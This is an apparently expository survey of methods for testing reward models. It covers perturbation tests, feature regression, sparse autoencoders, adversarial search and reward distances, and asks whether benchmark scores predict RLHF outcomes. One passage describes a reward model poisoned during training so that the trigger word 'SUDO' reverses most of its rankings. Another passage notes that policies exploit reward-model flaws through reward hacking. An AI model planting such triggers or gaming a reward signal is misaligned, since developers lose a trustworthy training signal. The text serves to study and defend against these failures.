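Perturbation tests change the text in ways that should not affect how a reward model ranks two responses, then check whether the ranking stays the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark. Some were mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitated everyday noise, such as typing mistakes and speech recognition errors, and a third group targeted code, mathematics or safety.

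The test compares rankings rather than scores because a change can legitimately lower a score. Ten stray quotation marks make any answer look worse, but they should lower both answers' scores about equally. The test result is the reward model's accuracy on the original pairs minus its accuracy on the altered ones.

In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore rank these pairs correctly without checking any mathematics. When researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

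Models of every type and size tested were brittle, including seven with scoring heads and three that generate a verdict. Some changes pushed accuracy well below 50 per cent. The scoring-head model that did best on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

A small drop in accuracy can hide many reversed rankings. If a change makes 10 correct rankings wrong and 5 wrong rankings correct, accuracy on 100 pairs falls by 5 points, although 15 rankings changed. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would pass most of these tests. Some of the changes may also alter the text's meaning, as deleting a random word can.

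Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to resist rewording. For each response y with a rating s, they added a paraphrase y′ and minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The second term penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On chat pairs, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 93.6 per cent to 78.3 per cent after the changes, while the new model's fell from 90.5 to 82.6. The new model was also more stable under changes other than paraphrasing. On safety pairs, though, the ordinary model was still more accurate after the changes, at 75.3 per cent against 73.1. In best-of-64 sampling and in fine-tuning on the selected responses, an AI judge preferred the new model's choices in up to 59 per cent of cases.

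### Explaining scores by labelled features

Feature regression works on existing responses, without any rewriting. Researchers label each response for a list of features and estimate how much each feature adds to the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, which the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn by accident. The researchers then fitted

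score = constant for the prompt + sum of (β × feature) + error,

where a feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. They call β the feature's imprint. Because every prompt has its own constant, the imprints depend only on differences between the two responses to the same prompt.

One study compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant. The first was trained on three datasets, and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, while the imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. The second model would therefore score a harmless, eloquent response 2.90 points above one that was neither, if the two matched on every other feature.

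An imprint is a correlation. If eloquent responses contain fewer factual errors and nobody has labelled the errors, the imprint for eloquence will include any reward for accuracy. The labels are also uncertain, because different language models labelled some features differently.

SEAL's second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the rejected response the higher score. It was 43 per cent for the first model and 26 per cent for the second. SEAL's abstract links the 26 per cent to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human raters, but the paper calculates it over the whole dataset. Disagreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the raters helps explain the figure. GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 per cent of pairs, so the last column covers only the rest.

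| First model's ranking | Second model's ranking | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the human choice | Matches | 48% | 86% |
| Does not match | Matches | 26% | 74% |
| Matches | Does not match | 8% | 47% |
| Does not match | Does not match | 18% | 34% |

Where training on the human labels failed to change the reward model's ranking, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with those labels too. Some of the labels may be wrong, or the two models may share a mistaken idea of what is helpful. The regression cannot distinguish these explanations. When Revel and colleagues read pairs themselves, they often could not tell which response was better.

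The third measure, alignment robustness, combines regression with rewriting. After a small language model changed the tone of 1 per cent of the pairs, the reward models' agreement with human rankings fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Sentiment was the only feature examined that had a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the preferred response less positive, the odds that a correct ranking became wrong rose by 13 per cent. These reward models have only 435 million parameters, so the numbers may not apply to current models, but the procedure does.

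### Looking inside the model

Regression can find only the features that someone has listed. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others. It is a small network that converts a hidden state h of the reward model into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (sum of the numbers in z).

The first term makes z keep the information in h, and the second pushes most of the numbers in z to zero. Researchers treat each position in z as a feature. They guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Then they set it to zero and measure how the score changes.

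*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early forum post, applies this procedure to a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Removing each of the 32,000 features would have taken too long, so the author estimated their effects from gradients and then removed only the 300 with the largest estimated effects, one at a time. Some features raised the score when a reply conceded that the user was right. Others lowered it for web addresses or for "I don't know". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Removing the matching features usually closed only part of the gap in score, and the search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences.

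Readers of the post found a likely source for one of these habits in the training data, where web addresses appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred response in 199. Another reader asked whether people could find the same flaws without an autoencoder, by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. The author replied that features also show what else an edit changed by accident, which is the problem that double rewriting addresses.

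*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to detect small changes that reverse a ranking. The researchers made these changes in three ways. In the first, GPT-4o reworded the parts of both responses that most affected the score, for up to 15 rounds. This reversed a Skywork reward model's ranking of 41 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs it had ranked correctly. In the second, they added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, which reversed 36 per cent. In the third, they put the word "SUDO" in the prompt for a reward model that other researchers had poisoned during training. This reversed 92.5 per cent of its correct rankings.

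The researchers then trained a small classifier to tell reversed pairs from ordinary ones. On GPT-4o's paraphrases, it was right 94.6 per cent of the time with the autoencoder's features and 50.9 per cent with the raw hidden states, about the same as guessing. When Claude wrote the paraphrases, accuracy with the autoencoder's features fell to 72.5 per cent. The classifier had probably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style as well as the instability.

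Repairing the rankings was harder than detecting the reversals. A learned correction to the Skywork model's scores restored 81.3 per cent of the rankings reversed by added phrases, but only 20.5 per cent of those reversed by paraphrasing. In the poisoned model, suppressing the 200 features most associated with paraphrasing restored 35.4 per cent of the reversed rankings, while suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8 per cent, so a feature can help to identify a failure without causing it.

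Internal activity may also fail to separate one fault from another. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that responses exploiting sycophancy and responses exploiting length occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal space. A detector trained on one kind also flagged the other, so it could detect a fault without identifying which one.

### Using the reward model to find its own mistakes

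Adversarial search requires no list of suspected features. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, use the reward model's own scores to guide the writing of responses that it misjudges. To find good responses with low scores, they start with a policy that already writes good responses. At each step, they take the policy's k most probable next tokens and choose the one that minimises

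r(x, text so far + token) − α · log π(token).

The first term lowers the score and the second keeps the text fluent. (The 2025 paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour improbable tokens, but the later workshop version has a minus sign.) Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of 0.5 and would bring the score to 1.0, while the same word in capitals has a probability of 0.1 and would bring it to 0.2. The search picks the lower total. With α at 0.2, the totals are 1.14 and 0.66, so it chooses the capitals. With α at 1, they are 1.69 and 2.50, so it chooses the ordinary word.

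To find bad responses with high scores, they reverse the procedure, using a policy trained on flipped preferences and choosing tokens that raise the score. They keep a new good response only if it scores below the bad response in the original pair, and a new bad response only if it scores above the original good one.

Random edits and prompts based on known features could find bad responses that the reward model rated too high, but they did poorly at finding good responses that it rated too low. The search succeeded at finding those. The search also adapts to the model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, by Pathmanathan and Huang, reports that the search exploited a weakness with multilingual text in a reward model built on Qwen but did not do so in one built on Mistral.

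They then added these failures to the training data with the correct labels and retrained the reward model. They had searched for failures only around the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. The retrained models were on average 35 to 45 per cent more robust when the researchers padded, repeated, capitalised or misspelled parts of the test responses, though they became slightly less robust to capitals in the 2025 experiments. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on one dataset and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on another. With 512 test pairs in each, both falls could be due to chance.

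The labels for the new pairs depend on the starting policies. If a policy meant to write good responses produces a bad one, retraining teaches the reward model to prefer it. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to check the quality of the search's output, and they suggest that people could label the new responses. The method finds failures but does not explain them, so someone still has to work out what they have in common. The search tries only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so finding no failures does not prove that the reward model is sound.

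### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Reward distances compare a learned reward function with the true one. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed one called EPIC in 2020, and Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a family called STARC in 2023. Both first remove differences that cannot affect which policy is best. For single replies to one prompt, this takes three steps:

1. Subtract each function's average score, since adding a constant to every response changes nothing.
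2. Divide by the standard deviation, since doubling every score leaves the best response the same.
3. Measure how far apart the results are. EPIC uses √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two functions. The distance is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they are exact opposites.

If the true rewards of three responses are 0, 1 and 2 and the learned scores are 10, 12 and 14, the distance is 0.

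Tasks with several steps allow another harmless difference. A reward function can pay an agent 5 points for picking up a key and take them back when the agent uses it. In general, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ does not change the best policy, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future reward. EPIC removes such payments by replacing the reward R(s, a, s′) for action a with

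R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. Every term in Φ then cancels. The draws can include transitions that are impossible in the task, whereas STARC uses the task's actual transitions. Skalse and colleagues also prove that STARC distances give an upper bound on how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong function.

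The distance depends on how the responses are weighted. In Gans's example, the reward overrates response C, which the reference model rarely gives. Weighting the three responses by their probability under the reference model gives a correlation of 0.88 between the reward and the true chance of being acceptable, and a distance of 0.25. With equal weights, the correlation is exactly zero and the distance is 0.71. A developer who plans to optimise hard should give more weight to responses like C, but would have to know about them first.

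A larger obstacle for language models is that nobody has the true reward function, and a gold reward model is an imperfect substitute. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information that RLHF uses. If one reward model's scores are twice another's, the distance between them is zero, but with the same β the first will move the policy much further.

### Matching tests to failures

| Failure | Test that can reveal it | What the test requires |
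|---|---|---|
| Preferences form cycles | Add up the log odds around loops of comparisons | Many judgements of the same pairs |
| Pooled labels hide disagreement between raters | Ask raters the same question twice, or offer three responses | Identified raters, or many three-way choices |
| Raters approve errors they cannot see | Compare their labels with judgements based on the full record | A reliable way to check the work |
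| Length, tone or formatting raises the score | Controlled pairs with double rewrites | A suspected feature, and a view of how much it should count |
| The ranking depends on exact wording | Perturbation test | Changes that preserve meaning |
| Several unintended features affect the score | Feature regression | Labels for every important feature |
| Nobody has thought of the feature responsible | Sparse autoencoder or adversarial search | Access to hidden states, or a policy to guide |
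| The model memorises exceptions instead of learning a rule | Counterfactual memorisation | Many training runs on different subsets |
| A hidden trigger reverses rankings | Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | Examples of the trigger |
| An AI judge favours one position | Show the responses in both orders | A second judgement for each pair |
| Rare responses get scores that are far too high | Adversarial search, or a reward distance that covers them | An independent judgement of their quality |

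## Do benchmark scores predict how a reward model will perform in training?

Developers commonly choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses already sorted into better and worse. Testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, takes about eight minutes. Training a language model against the reward model and then testing it takes far longer, so a benchmark is valuable if its scores predict how well the trained model will perform.

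### From pairs to four-way choices

*RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was the first general benchmark for reward models used in RLHF. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, each with one better and one worse response. The difference is often subtle but checkable, such as a bug or a false statement. In some pairs, the worse response looks polished but answers the wrong prompt. A reward model's score depends on how many pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing would get half right.

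High scores soon became harder to interpret. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that one reward model reached 95 per cent, and that the Skywork developers removed 4,957 pairs from their training data because those pairs overlapped with RewardBench's prompts.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. A reward model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90 per cent of the time would rank it above all three only 73 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

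| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Score of the top model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It meets an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | The result is correct | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question the user asked | 98.4 |
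| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 |

The method of checking varied by domain. Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate, programs tested the exact constraints, and the researchers checked every maths problem by hand. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores (84.1 for the model in the table), so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

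Ties tests the size of score gaps as well as their order. Suppose the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1. Both right answers score higher than the wrong one, but red beats green by 3 points, while green beats brown by only 1. The reward model loses credit because training on these scores would push a policy towards "red" over "green" more strongly than it would push the policy away from wrong answers.

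Other benchmarks use different kinds of labels. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RM-Bench has right and wrong answers in three styles each, which gives nine pairs per prompt. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *RMB* with more than 18,000 pairs across 49 everyday scenarios and used GPT-4 to score the responses. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 75 to 78 per cent of a sample of pairs. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) combines 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers and 32 sampled responses each.

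### Leading scores in 2026

The model in the table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is a Bradley–Terry reward model. Its family was trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, according to *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. A comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026) still ranks it first among single-score reward models, at 84.1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a higher overall score for a system that combines a rubric, a general quality score and programs that check exact constraints.

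The average score doesn't show how much systems differ in individual categories. The rubric method in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scored higher than a Skywork model in the same test on precise instruction following (81.9 to 64.1), but much lower on safety (72.4 to 96.7).

Top scores on RM-Bench are now close to the maximum. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model with 88.9 per cent on the easy pairs and 42.1 per cent on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A newer 8-billion-parameter version scores 97.6 per cent on the easy pairs and 93.5 per cent on the hard ones. RewardBench 2 was still a common test for new methods in mid-2026, while benchmarks such as RMGAP and Personalized RewardBench cover narrower abilities.

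### Choosing responses and training policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how reward models perform in use. For best-of-n sampling, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from Ai2, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. Factuality scores were the most predictive, and Maths scores strongly predicted results in maths and coding.

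The high correlation depends partly on the model that wrote the responses. The researchers also tried stronger models, but most of their 16 responses were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model chose. The benchmark score is therefore likely to matter less when a developer runs best-of-n with a strong model on easy questions.

Zhou and colleagues found that RMB rankings generally agreed with best-of-5 results on outside tests, while RewardBench rankings agreed poorly. Tests that required picking the best of several responses predicted these results better than tests that compared two. The relation is weaker for personal preferences, where Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.26 between rankings on their benchmark and best-of-n results.

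Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own line, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three from the same line, trained on flipped labels | 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7 and 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |
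| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two from the same line, trained on different prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

Low benchmark scores were a useful warning of poor results in training. Among the nine well-matched reward models, however, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the trained policy. All nine produced policies about as good as Ai2's DPO-trained version of the model, which scored 60.3.

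The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was the best at picking responses in best-of-16 sampling but one of the worst for PPO training. Training with it raised the policy's result by only 0.4 points, while training with the reward model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Among the 14 reward models that scored at least 49, the correlation between benchmark score and result, calculated from the published figures, was +0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO.

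Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to mismatches between the reward model and the training run. They tested two, and a mismatch in starting model hurt results more than a mismatch in prompts, even though the starting models, Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, share the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

The cause is still unclear. The researchers showed in a separate test that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, but did not establish that this preference spoils training. The finding also rests on five mismatched reward models and a single policy, so the size of the effect could differ with other models.

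Scores on another benchmark would not have predicted training performance any better. Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. The Llama-based models did well on all of these benchmarks.

### When higher scores go with worse results

Frick, Li and colleagues had people judge the trained policies in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They took nine popular reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench and had each one score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. They paired the top-scoring response to each prompt, as the chosen one, with a response from a random rank, as the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without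 knowing which model had written which answer.

The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest rating, 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. A reward model's size was a poor predictor of its policy's rating. A reward model with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-rated policy, and the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 produced a better policy than the 20-billion-parameter version.

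RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with these ratings. The researchers had selected only high-scoring models, so this does not mean that a lower-scoring reward model would have been a better choice in general. Within such a narrow group, small differences in score may reflect how closely developers had tuned their models to the benchmark.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a good average can hide a weakness in any one domain, which a policy can then exploit.

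These figures are uncertain because they come from only nine models. If the models were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.77 would run from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared 12 metrics across 12 domains, so some combinations were likely to fit the nine ratings well by chance. Arena visitors may also reward style. Adjusting the ratings for style slightly lowered their correlation with accuracy on human votes but did not change their correlation with accuracy on checkable answers.

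### Why equal accuracy can give unequal results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a larger set of comparisons with simulated preferences. They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they divided the gain in gold score from optimising against the copy by the gain from optimising against the gold model. A result of 0.75 would mean that the copy delivered three quarters of the possible improvement.

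The correlation between a copy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy helped predict this ratio, but copies with similar accuracy often gave quite different results.

Accuracy would be a complete guide if true quality and error were independent and normally distributed. Wen and colleagues express the relation as an integral, which simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π,

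where s is the fraction of a high score that is real, as in Gao and colleagues' formula for normally distributed errors. An accuracy of 75 per cent gives s = 0.5, so half of any high score is error. An accuracy of 85 per cent gives s = 0.8.

Several real combinations of gold model and copy did not follow this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every copy, including some about as accurate as copies of the first. The copies' errors must therefore have differed in kind as well as amount, for example by being concentrated on responses that selection favours.

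How well accuracy predicted results also depended on which responses the test compared. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the test paired middling responses with poor ones, and PPO results when it paired excellent responses with middling ones. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, until most of its responses already score well. Using five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions, while rewording the test prompts made the predictions for PPO worse. Calibration error barely predicted results, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

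Accuracy seems to be a weaker guide for judges that write out their reasons. *R-Align* (2026) compared judges that were 73 to 76 per cent accurate on one benchmark. Their accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained against them. A score that also required sound reasoning correlated at 0.95, although the comparison included judges that the researchers had trained to reason soundly.

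### Accurate but slow

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor training signal if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how much the scores differ using reward variance, the average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score of the policy's responses to the same prompt.

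Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C each about a third of the time and almost never gives D. Two reward models rank the four responses correctly and use the same range of scores.

| Response | Policy's probability | Wide reward model | Narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| C | 1/3 | −0.2 | 0.96 |
| D (worst) | Almost 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.24 | 0.00027 |

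Both have an accuracy of 100 per cent, and best-of-n picks the same response with either. In reinforcement learning they behave very differently. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the response more likely. Training changes that number in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

For A, this is 0.2 with the wide model and 0.0067 with the narrow one. With a step size of 1 and no KL penalty, the first step raises A's probability from 33.3 to 40.2 per cent with the wide model, but only to 33.6 per cent with the narrow one. With small steps, the policy needs 30 times as much training to improve by the same amount under the narrow model. Nearly all of the narrow model's range separates D from the rest, which doesn't help a policy that never writes D.

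Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for language models. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. For example, a policy that often wrote D would learn quickly from the narrow model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

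They tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. A sixth ranked responses exactly as the gold model did but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows how each property correlated with the gain in gold score after one pass through the training prompts.

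| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and both kinds of accuracy | 0.94 |

The squeezed model was perfectly accurate, yet training on it raised the gold score much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. During the first two passes, training on one of the learned reward models improved the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. That advantage disappeared with longer training, because the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from the gold model and could reverse through reward hacking.

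The negative figures for accuracy depend heavily on the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to make their point. Among the other five models, accuracy on the policy's own responses rose with variance, from 58.7 per cent at the lowest variance to 66 per cent at the highest. Razin and colleagues also note that accuracy and gains are not always negatively related. The experiment shows that accuracy alone is insufficient, but not that developers should prefer inaccurate reward models.

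In a second experiment, they trained several policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The most effective reward model depended on the starting policy and was not always the most accurate one. Low variance might also help explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models worked poorly with a Tulu policy, but their experiments did not test this.

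### Choosing a reward model

A high RewardBench 2 score is a good reason to pick a reward model for best-of-n, especially if the score is also high in the domain where the model will be used. For reinforcement learning, a low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but scores above a certain cut-off are a poor guide to which one will train the best policy. The cut-off was somewhere between 42 and 50 in Malik and colleagues' experiments, but it could differ for another policy.

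Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the data and training method of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. Developers can then apply both to a starting model from the same lineage as their policy, using prompts like those in the planned training run.

Developers can also measure reward variance before training, without labels. They sample several responses to each training prompt, score them, and put different reward models' scores on a common scale. But variance cannot replace accuracy. In Razin and colleagues' second experiment, a small Gemma-based reward model had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. It was also inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.
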